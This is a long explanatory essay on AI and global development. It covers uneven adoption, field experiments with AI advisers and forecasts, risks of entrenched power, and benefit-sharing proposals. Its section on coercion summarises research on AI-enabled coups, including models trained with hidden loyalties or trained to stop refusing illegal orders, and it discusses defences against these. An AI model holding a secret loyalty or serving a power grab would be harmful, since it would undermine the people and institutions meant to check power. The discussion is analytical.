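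But people with access to AI do not necessarily benefit from it. Ramesh, the invented farmer without a well, could sow the same seed as Gurdev and still not profit from using fertiliser.

### How uneven is the use?

In April 2025 nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The World Bank puts the share at 5.8 percent in the richer middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in the poorer ones and 0.7 percent in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than two people in a thousand there used ChatGPT, compared with about 230 in a thousand in high-income countries. These figures are rough because they come from web traffic data, which can count one person's phone and laptop as two users, and they are more than a year old.

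Differences in the work people do explain only part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. Chatbots are most useful in office jobs, which are more common in rich countries. But the World Bank estimates that the share of jobs that could use generative AI is only about three times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones, while internet users in high-income countries are 36 times more likely to use ChatGPT.

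In 2026 the World Bank also surveyed about 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries: India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. In the table, "AI agent" means a system that carries out a series of steps by itself.

| Share of firms using | Six developing countries | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots, small firms (5–19 workers) | 17% | 24% |
| Chatbots, larger firms | 27% | 51% |
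| Agents or automated workflows, small firms | 8% | 14% |
| Agents or automated workflows, larger firms | 14% | 42% |

Small firms in the developing countries are not far behind small American ones, but larger firms trail their American counterparts by a wide margin, especially in the use of agents. However, the survey left out farms and businesses with fewer than five workers, and none of the six countries is low-income. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people.

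A business needs very little to start using a chatbot, but more to get something worthwhile out of it. In Nigeria, 21 percent of the firms that keep mainly handwritten records use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

### What people need besides the model

The most basic complements are physical, and the World Bank's figures show how far apart countries are.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
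| --- | --- | --- |
| People with electricity (2023) | Less than half | Nearly all |
| People using the internet (2024) | About a quarter | 93% |
| Adults with a mobile phone (2024) | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |

Using AI requires electricity, and a connection to the grid does not guarantee a reliable supply. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts. Many state-owned utilities have to sell to rural households below cost, so they lose money on every extra unit and limit the hours of supply. Even strong rural demand for AI may therefore give these utilities no reason to improve service.

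An internet connection is often available but too expensive. Of the 3.4 billion people without mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live where there is a signal. A slow connection can also make a good tool less useful. In Thailand, nurses used a Google system to check photographs of patients' eyes for a complication of diabetes. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute in the clinics, which slowed the queue. The system also rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training pictures.

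A basic phone can deliver advice by voice or text, but most AI apps need a smartphone. In South Asia, women are up to 40 percent less likely than men to own one, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026). Price is part of the problem, and governments can lower it. After Kenya removed its 16 percent sales tax on handsets, purchases more than tripled.

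To work well in local languages, models need text in those languages, an input with no close equivalent for wheat except perhaps breeding for local conditions. More than 60 percent of the data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, are in English. In tests on 16 African languages with little digitised text, models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate than in English and French. ChatGPT recognised only 10 to 20 percent of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million Nigerians speak.

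Those results probably understate what the newest models can do, and the gap varies by language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes tests in which Google's Gemini 2.0, already an old model, sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Results for Wolof were among the weakest, and translating into African languages was harder than the other tasks. A model that handles the local language can still fail if its training data came from elsewhere. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in rich countries.

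Basic digital skills are scarce even in parts of Asia that are building AI companies. The UNDP reports that in Asia and the Pacific, roughly a quarter of people in cities can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet, and in the countryside the share is below a fifth. People who cannot check a sum will find it hard to notice a chatbot's arithmetic errors.

Electricity raised output only after factory owners had redesigned their factories around it, so the complement they needed most was management. In the World Bank's survey, firms with above-average management practices were 17 percent more likely to use AI, though this is a correlation, and well-run firms may adopt most new things sooner. But experiments suggest that managers can learn. In one, simply telling start-ups how other firms had used AI raised adoption by 44 percent and almost doubled their revenues.

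Working institutions are the hardest complement to measure. By mid-2026 Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries with a published national AI strategy, but a government can publish a strategy and do little else. In Kenya's courts, staff once took up to ten days to find a mediator for a case, and with an algorithm they now assign most cases within a day. The courts could do this because they already had accredited mediators and records of past cases. In many countries such records are scattered across paper manuals, old computers and the memories of staff, so an algorithm would have little data to use. Vague laws on data and liability also make firms put off using AI, and some firms cannot get the foreign currency to pay for it.

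### Weaker workers gain, weaker businesses lose

If skills are a complement, skilled people should gain most from AI. Several well-known experiments found the opposite.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Output rose by 15 percent on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved most, while the best worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and the quality gap between good and bad writers shrank. Among Japanese taxi drivers, an AI system that suggested where to find passengers narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled drivers by 14 percent.

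The experiment in Kenya turned out differently. For *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls and car washes. From May to November 2023, a randomly chosen half could ask a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp. Four-fifths of the owners had never used generative AI.

On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while stronger ones may have done over 15 percent better. According to the academic version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice but differed in which advice they acted on. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions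 that did not suit their business. The World Bank writes that stronger owners got more tailored advice from the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that both groups got similar advice.

A made-up example shows how reasonable advice can do harm. Two shopkeepers buy flour at 80 shillings a bag and sell it at 100. The adviser tells both to cut prices by 10 percent to attract customers. At 90 shillings, each bag earns 10 instead of 20, so a shopkeeper has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. One works this out and ignores the suggestion, but the other cuts his prices, sells a third more flour and loses a third of his profit.

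The most likely explanation for the experiments' differing results is that AI replaces some skills and makes others more valuable. A support agent has a narrow problem, a supervisor, and a customer who soon reveals whether the answer worked. A beginner doesn't know what experienced colleagues would write, and the AI assistant supplies that knowledge. A shopkeeper has to choose which problem to work on and may wait months to learn whether he chose well. The AI adviser gives him ideas, but he still has to pick the good ones, which is the skill a struggling owner is most likely to lack.

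An experiment with 758 management consultants fits this explanation. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that on tasks that suited GPT-4, below-average consultants improved by 43 percent and the others by 17 percent. On a task chosen to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

The Kenyan result is less certain than an overall average would be, because it depends on splitting the sample into groups. The evidence that strong businesses gained is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. Models have also improved a lot since 2023. A better model would give fewer bad suggestions, but it would still have only the information the owner gave it about his shop.

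Tools for narrower tasks have done better in Africa. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, a maths tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about five dollars per pupil. A randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities found that mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. Evidence from the poorest countries is thinner. In Sierra Leone, teachers increasingly chose an AI assistant on WhatsApp over a web search because it was cheaper and more useful, but their preference does not show whether their pupils learned more. In health care, only 0.2 percent of articles on the use of AI measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

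### Farm advice by phone

Farming is the closest test of whether AI can reach the people whom the new seeds reached late. Governments have long employed extension agents to give farmers technical advice, but India has one agent for about every 5,000 farmers, and Nigeria one for every 5,000 to 10,000. Advice in person can cost $30 to $35 per farmer a year, compared with as little as $0.15 by phone.

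The most impressive results come from the weakest comparisons. iSDA's Virtual Agronomist, a chatbot that gives advice for individual plots in seven African countries, covered 200,000 plots in its first year. Its users harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not use it. But farmers chose whether to sign up, and those who did may already have been better farmers or had more money for fertiliser.

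Researchers ran a randomised trial of Ama Krushi, a phone advice service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha that now has more than 7 million users. The service improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, and its benefits were worth 9 to 15 times its cost. However, it began in 2018 and added AI later, so the trial may be better evidence for phone advice in general than for AI.

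A chatbot can also invent an answer. A family that uses the wrong dose of pesticide could lose its harvest, and advice that suits Kenya's Rift Valley may do harm in Bihar. Developers reduce this risk by making the model draw on checked local sources and sending difficult questions to a person, so they still need some agronomists, who are scarce.

### A monsoon forecast for 38 million farmers

Farmers can receive weather forecasts on simpler phones, but the forecasts take more work to produce. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive locally to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The date matters because seed sown after a first burst of rain can die if a dry spell follows.

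Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain how they built the system. They started from what a farmer already knows, which is whether the rains have come yet:

chance that the rains start next week, if they have not started yet = historical chance for that week ÷ historical chance of still waiting

In one region, the historical chance of the rains arriving in the week after 26 June was 9 percent. Based on the published figures, farmers were still waiting for the rains on that date in only about 21.4 percent of years. For a farmer still waiting, the chance of the rains arriving that week was therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.214, or about 42 percent.

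At longer range, AI weather models alone did not reliably improve on this simple rule, which Aitken and colleagues had built from Indian rain-gauge records. The team therefore combined two of the models with the rule. A week ahead, the combination's predicted probabilities had about 15 percent less error than the rule's, and they were still slightly better four weeks ahead. In 2025 the combination correctly predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance. Without decades of local rainfall records, the AI models would have been much less useful.

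Nobody has yet published a measured effect on these farmers' harvests or incomes. The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the project, estimates that the forecasts probably earn farmers over $100 for every dollar the government spends, but this is a projection. Precision Development, a non-profit that helped deliver the messages, quotes his estimate in *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers*.

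Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether farmers change their decisions in response to a forecast, because one season's harvest can mislead. A farmer warned of a dry spell may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If the rains are good, he will harvest less than his neighbours even though the warning was worth having. Checking decisions is a sound way to test whether a forecast is useful, provided farmers understand it, but it cannot show how large the gains are or which farmers get most of them.

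Earlier trials show that farmers sometimes respond to forecasts. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, researchers gave a local forecast to about 250 villages in Telangana, India, about 40 days before the monsoon. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, says the forecast would have been right about 73 percent of the time over the past fifty years. The Innovation Commission (2025) reports that farmers who had expected a shorter season than was forecast planted more land and spent 34 percent more before the harvest, while those who had expected a longer one cut back. The World Bank presents this as a success for AI, though J-PAL credits only "recent advances in weather modeling".

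Other trials were less encouraging. In Colombia, text messages with forecasts and prices reduced labour costs by about $103 per farmer, but the estimate is imprecise. Similar messages in the Indian state of Maharashtra had no detectable effect.

A forecast could favour farmers other than those who gained first from the seeds. The start of the monsoon matters less to Gurdev, who has a well, than to Ramesh, who depends on rain. But Ramesh can spend a third more on his crop only if he can get an affordable loan. He can more easily act on bad news, by planting less or looking for other work.

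### Catching up or falling behind?

When the World Bank announced its report in August 2026, it argued that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline" and wanted these countries to adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions, saying they did not need large models or big data centres. The UNDP fears a repeat of the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled far ahead of places that had been almost as rich in 1800.

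The World Bank and the UNDP disagree less than they seem to. The World Bank says the benefits it promises depend on better electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions, and warns that AI could widen gaps without them. The UNDP accepts that AI can help poorer countries catch up, but expects the gaps to widen if governments do not act. Most of the UNDP's evidence is about how unequal countries already are, which makes widening gaps plausible but does not prove that AI is causing them.

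The World Bank's projections partly support the UNDP. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises the growth that advanced economies can sustain in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year, and that of developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 percent. Both groups gain, but the developing economies' lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At those rates, their output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, instead of about 25. On average, developing economies would still catch up, but much more slowly. The projection assumes that adoption stays as unequal as it is now, and unequal adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains.

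The poorest countries are also worse placed to use AI than an average for developing countries suggests. India has AI companies, cheap mobile data and a ministry that can send messages to 38 million farmers. A country where most people have no electricity cannot copy India's messaging programme soon, however good or cheap the model is.

The UNDP's best example is One Laptop per Child, which sent computers to schools in poor countries. Many sat unused because teachers had no training and little suitable material. India's forecasters avoided that mistake by sending short texts to phones farmers already owned, after discussing the wording with groups of farmers. But text messages cannot directly reach the 37 percent of adults in low-income countries who have no mobile phone.

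## Could AI entrench power in ways that seeds could not?

People who have never used AI can still come under the power of those who control it. A landowner in the wheat districts could put pressure on his neighbours through water or credit, but he needed workers at harvest, and they had votes. His profits could buy more land but not a better seed than everyone else's. People who think AI is more dangerous argue that it could remove these limits:

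1. Those who hold power have shared gains partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Transformative AI could end much of that need.
3. A lead in AI may help its holder build a bigger lead.
4. AI can also do the work of surveillance and coercion.
5. Power that someone gains this way could therefore be harder to contest than a landowner's.

### Did rulers share because they needed people?

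*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because no state has ever been able to run without them. Citizens staff government offices, pay taxes and serve in the army. A ruler who needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and grant political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education, and both countries later became democracies.

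States that live mainly on oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a rough test because they depend less on their people's work. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's spent more on their people because they faced a credible threat of revolt. So a government that doesn't need its people's work may still share its wealth with them, but it has one less reason to.

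People have also held broad rights without much leverage from their labour. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when labourers were plentiful and hardly anyone paid income tax. Botswana's government gets a large part of its revenue from diamonds, yet in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966. Pensioners in rich countries no longer work, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions.

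These cases show that a vote can protect people whose work nobody needs, but not that it protects them as well as people whose work is needed. India's landless labourers had the same vote as the farmers, but farmers also had grain that the government wanted, and they won price guarantees while labourers' real wages stagnated or fell in most states. Pensioners also have the vote, but they live among workers who expect to draw a pension one day. In Kuwait, where oil pays for nearly everything, an elected parliament had real powers for much of the period after 1963. The emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years, and Kuwaitis had no income tax to withhold in protest.

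Strong institutions seem to help most when they exist before the money arrives. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries which were already fairly democratic did not. A modest version of the claim about labour is therefore right. Being needed for their labour is one of several protections people have, and those who lose it depend more on the others.

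### Could AI end the need for workers and taxpayers?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern, because a system that can do almost any mental task can also do the new jobs people would otherwise move into. The new seeds, by contrast, created more farm work.

Wages might rise before they fall. If AI does nine tasks out of ten, the tenth limits how much firms can produce, so they will pay people well to do it. Wages fall only when the remaining tasks can no longer occupy everyone who needs a job. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, based on simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which wages climb and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that relied on falling wages as a warning would therefore be warned late.

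AI could weaken a ruler's incentive to educate people. In a made-up example, educating a child costs the government 100,000 dollars, and she later pays 150,000 dollars more in tax than she would have without schooling. Even a selfish ruler would fund her education. If AI can do her job and the extra tax falls to 30,000 dollars, the government loses 70,000 dollars on her education, and a selfish ruler will fund it only if somebody can make him.

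Governments are still a long way from this position. In 2022, taxes on companies provided only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from what people earned, spent and owned. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

The direct evidence on jobs is mixed and somewhat dated. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Both studies came before companies used AI agents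 widely. More recently, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* how their colleagues at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. They concluded that the models could not yet automate their jobs.

The need for workers might fall first in high-income countries, where the World Bank finds that a much larger share of jobs could use generative AI. AI may make workers in these jobs more productive rather than replace them. But many of these workers are educated, well connected and used to being heard, advantages that landless labourers lacked when tractors arrived.

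*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work, objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This is a fair objection to any forecast of full automation. The argument about power doesn't depend on full automation, since a government could lose much of its interest in ordinary people while some of them still had jobs. But partial automation would leave some people with a lot of leverage. If only humans could repair power lines, a strike by a few thousand repair workers might stop an economy that ran mostly on AI.

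Governments could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. India's farmers had more bargaining power. They relied on the government for cheap fertiliser and guaranteed prices, but the government relied on them to feed the cities. People living on an income from AI taxes could still vote, but there would be little they could withhold from the government. Voting might protect them well enough in Norway, which has managed its oil wealth well, but it would protect them much less in a country where the government already ignores or rigs elections.

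### Does a lead in AI grow by itself?

A farmer who grew the new wheat could sow part of his harvest, but the seed was no better than what he had sown the year before. AI models, however, can help researchers build better models. If the leading company has the best model for this research, it may pull further ahead.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

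According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but the margin of error is wide. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of about twice.

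Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and on how efficiently the developer uses that power:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

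Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four with no change in the growth of compute, efficiency must contribute three, so researchers have to find improvements three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of discovery = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power for experiments, three times the discoveries would take 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, but guesses that the figure is now nearer ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If the acceleration kept compounding, a naive extrapolation suggests that AI would become far more capable than people (superintelligence) within a year.

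There are good reasons not to extrapolate so simply, since METR's measurements cover tasks with clear answers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable on commercial and perhaps safety grounds, but voters and legislators will struggle to contest a company's lead if they don't know how large it is. Outside review still did some good. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the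 company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, while about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement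 a major factor in its growing capabilities. He used the term for AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements may be true. Things could have changed in a few weeks, or AI could do much of the work without speeding up the whole process, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu also had a product to promote, and an interview is weaker evidence than a technical assessment. So it seems safer to conclude that AI has clearly sped up research at one leading company and perhaps at others.

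That does not prove that the leader is pulling away from its rivals. Mantell and Stewart report that, in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If AI was giving Anthropic a large private advantage, it had not yet produced a large public lead. Researchers change jobs, companies study each other's products, and every developer can use AI to write code.

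However, a gap in capability can grow even if the delay stays the same. Suppose one company always stays three months behind the leader. If both improve twice as fast, those three months contain what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the old pace, they contain two and a half years. By this reasoning, the lag of a few months between open-weight and closed models could become more important even if it never lengthened. The leader would still have to turn its better model into money, weapons or political influence before the follower caught up, and factories and armies take much longer than three months to build.

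### Can AI do the work of surveillance and coercion?

In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos's marines drove their tanks towards a crowd on a highway in Manila. Civilians knelt and prayed in front of the tanks, and the marines did not fire. Marcos fled the country two days later. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces, who can refuse an order or join a revolt.

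AI could weaken this protection. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) discuss systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A head of state or general could replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a loyalty that its other users don't know about. A few senior officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in an established democracy.

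Surveillance is more advanced, but people can still evade it, as Punjab's farmers did when they timed their fires to avoid the satellites. More cameras and better software would prevent some of this evasion. It is harder for the government to stop local officials from ignoring violations, because they live among the people they are supposed to report. A government that could send fines automatically would need fewer local officials.

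Critics of the coup argument say that a plotter who relied on AI instead of soldiers would have to trust it with weapons and would have few people left to keep it in check, so he might lose power to the AI. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it would not reassure anyone else. Critics add that using force would still require vehicles, fuel and repairs, and that few armies could soon replace most of their troops with machines. They also argue that if the courts, the opposition and other parts of the army had equally good AI, they could use it to expose the plan.

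A model could also refuse, as the marines did, if its developer trained it to reject illegal orders. A company may set limits too, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. But a person who controls the training can train a model to stop refusing much more easily than a general can change the minds of a thousand soldiers. Every copy of a model is also likely to respond the same way, whereas soldiers decide separately.

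For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check models for hidden loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one independent supplier. These measures would work best before anybody has a large lead. For example, a government cannot buy from a second supplier if nobody else makes a comparable system.

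### Would this power be harder to contest than a landowner's?

If each of the first four claims has a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This figure understates the danger, because some routes to entrenchment don't need all four. A ruler with automated police could keep power in a country well behind in AI research, and a company with a very large lead might dictate terms to governments while most people still had jobs.

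Land is also more durable than AI. In India, the effects of zamindari rule on landholding outlasted the system by some sixty years. An AI model may be out of date within months, its owner has to keep buying new chips, and the leading developer keeps changing. A company that stopped investing would lose its position far sooner than a landlord who neglected his fields.

This is a serious reason to doubt that AI power must last. The danger is that someone would use a temporary lead to get something permanent, such as control of the army, a law that excludes competitors, or contracts that a government cannot afford to cancel. Similarly, the landlords of Oudh turned Britain's temporary need for allies into permanent rights.

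AI could also strengthen people who want to contest power, as the new seeds strengthened the farmers who helped end Congress's dominance. It can give people skills as well as income. A tenant could ask a chatbot to explain a land record or draft an appeal, and a small party could translate its leaflets into a dozen languages or search a long budget for favours to the governing party's friends. Groups that could never afford lawyers, translators and accountants would gain most.

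How much AI helps a government's opponents will depend on what was holding them back. It is very useful to an opposition party that lacks skills, but better leaflets won't help much if the police arrest anyone who hands them out. Farmers in India could turn their gains into votes, but Suharto's Indonesia barred parties from organising in the villages, and AI would not have changed that. A government can also use the same tools as its opponents, and can usually afford more computing power.

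Opponents of AI's effects may also have less time to organize. India's Congress party first lost national power in 1977, more than a decade after the new wheat arrived, and farmers needed those years to earn money, form alliances and find a party. If AI changed an economy in three or four years, someone might secure control of the army or rewrite the law before the people who lost out had worked out what they had in common.

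The table compares the two technologies. "Raises" and "lowers" describe how each difference affects the risk of entrenched power from AI, compared with seeds.

| | High-yielding seeds | AI | Effect on the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical success | They raised yields across much of the world. | It already does useful work at scale. | Alike |
| Complementary inputs | Farmers with water, fertiliser and credit gained first. | People with electricity, skills and good data gain first. | Alike |
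| Choice of problems | Foundations and governments chose which crops to improve. | Companies and governments choose what to build. | Alike |
| Keeping a copy | Farmers could save wheat and rice seed. | Users of closed models never get a copy, and large open models need expensive chips. | Raises |
| Demand for workers | The crops needed more weeding and harvesting. | It could reduce the need for people in most jobs. | Raises |
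| Making the next version | A bigger harvest did not produce better seed. | Models help researchers build their successors. | Raises, if the leader can keep the advantage |
| Coercion | Seeds could not watch or threaten anyone. | It can help with surveillance and might replace some police and soldiers. | Raises |
| Time to respond | Farmers had about a decade to organise. | Large changes could come within a few years. | Raises |
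| Life of the advantage | The land that benefited lasts for generations. | Models and chips soon go out of date. | Lowers, unless the holder gains something permanent first |
| Who may lose work first | Machines that came with the seeds threatened labourers with little influence. | Many exposed workers are educated and politically active. | Lowers |
| Help for outsiders | Farmers gained income and a reason to organise. | People can also get advice, translation and legal help. | Lowers, where people are free to organise |

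## What would sharing the benefits of AI have to include?

Benefit sharing is the usual name for deliberate arrangements that give people outside the firms and countries developing AI a part of its gains. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that could be shared: money, access to AI systems, and the resources to develop AI. They add that a voice in governance could be a fourth. Suppose a health ministry in a poor country wants help reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It could receive any of the following:

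- Money: a yearly payment, which it can spend on AI or on nurses.
- Use: free access for its clinics to a foreign company's X-ray service.
- The means to build and adapt: computing power, trained staff, and a model it can keep and retrain on local X-rays.
- A say: a vote on the body that decides which safety tests a model must pass, or when a supplier may cut a country off.

If a company ends its free AI service for reading X-rays, a ministry that relied on it goes back to reading them by hand unless it has its own model and staff.

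Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) drew nearly the same distinctions in *Democratising AI*. They argued that a say in decisions comes first, because the people affected may not want the widest possible access. Few people need an AI tool for discovering drugs, and somebody could use one to find new poisons. Voters might sensibly restrict the tool to licensed laboratories and share the medicines instead.

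A say in decisions about AI is also the hardest of the four to get. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of which countries had joined seven recent international AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

### Why would anyone share?

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for benefit sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology for themselves. The third motive is strategic, because a government with leading AI companies can use benefits to win allies, open markets, or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

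What a government shares is likely to depend on which of these motives it has. A government that wants loyal allies has good reason to offer them use of its companies' services, because they will then depend on it, but less reason to help them build their own. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions.

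Wiaterek and Snoeij think the strategic motive is prevailing. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic samples for research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They want such countries to look for their own bargaining power, and suggest India as an example, which was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025.

India's market attracts offers. In November 2025, OpenAI made one of its paid ChatGPT plans free there for a year. This gave people use of the product, but OpenAI could decide when to end the offer. A small country with few paying customers has much less to bargain with, unless it joins with others.

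The table sets out the main proposals for sharing.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Can the giver withdraw it? | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall commitment | An AI company, if its profits become enormous | The company sets the terms, and a separate body may spend the money | Not easily, if the contract is binding | OpenAI dropped its profit cap in 2025 |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, AI companies or both | Usually one national government | A legislature can cut the payments | OpenAI proposed an American fund in April 2026 |
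| International fund for computing and training | Governments, companies and charities | Mostly the donors | Future money and cloud access, yes; skills, no | The UN Secretary-General has asked for $3 billion |
| Open-weight releases | The developer | The developer | Existing copies, no; the next model, yes | Chinese companies release most of the strongest models |
| International research network | Governments and charities | Whoever sits on its board | Funding, yes; published models, no | AI has no equivalent of the crop-breeding centres |

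### Promises made before the money arrives

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The payment would work like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's profit as a share of world output. The company would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

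Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The first bracket ends at $268 billion and the second at $2,680 billion, so the company owes

0.01 × (2,680 − 268) + 0.20 × (5,000 − 2,680) = 24 + 464 = $488 billion

or about a tenth of its profit. If the company had only a 1 percent chance of ever earning so much, the expected cost of the promise in 2019 would have been about $650 million in 2010 dollars, after allowing for the long wait. That is only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

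The brackets start very high. World output in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so a company would have owed nothing on its first $117 billion of profit. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about $132 billion that year and would have owed roughly $150 million. The clause insures against one company taking a large part of the world's income, but does very little about smaller gains that add up across many companies.

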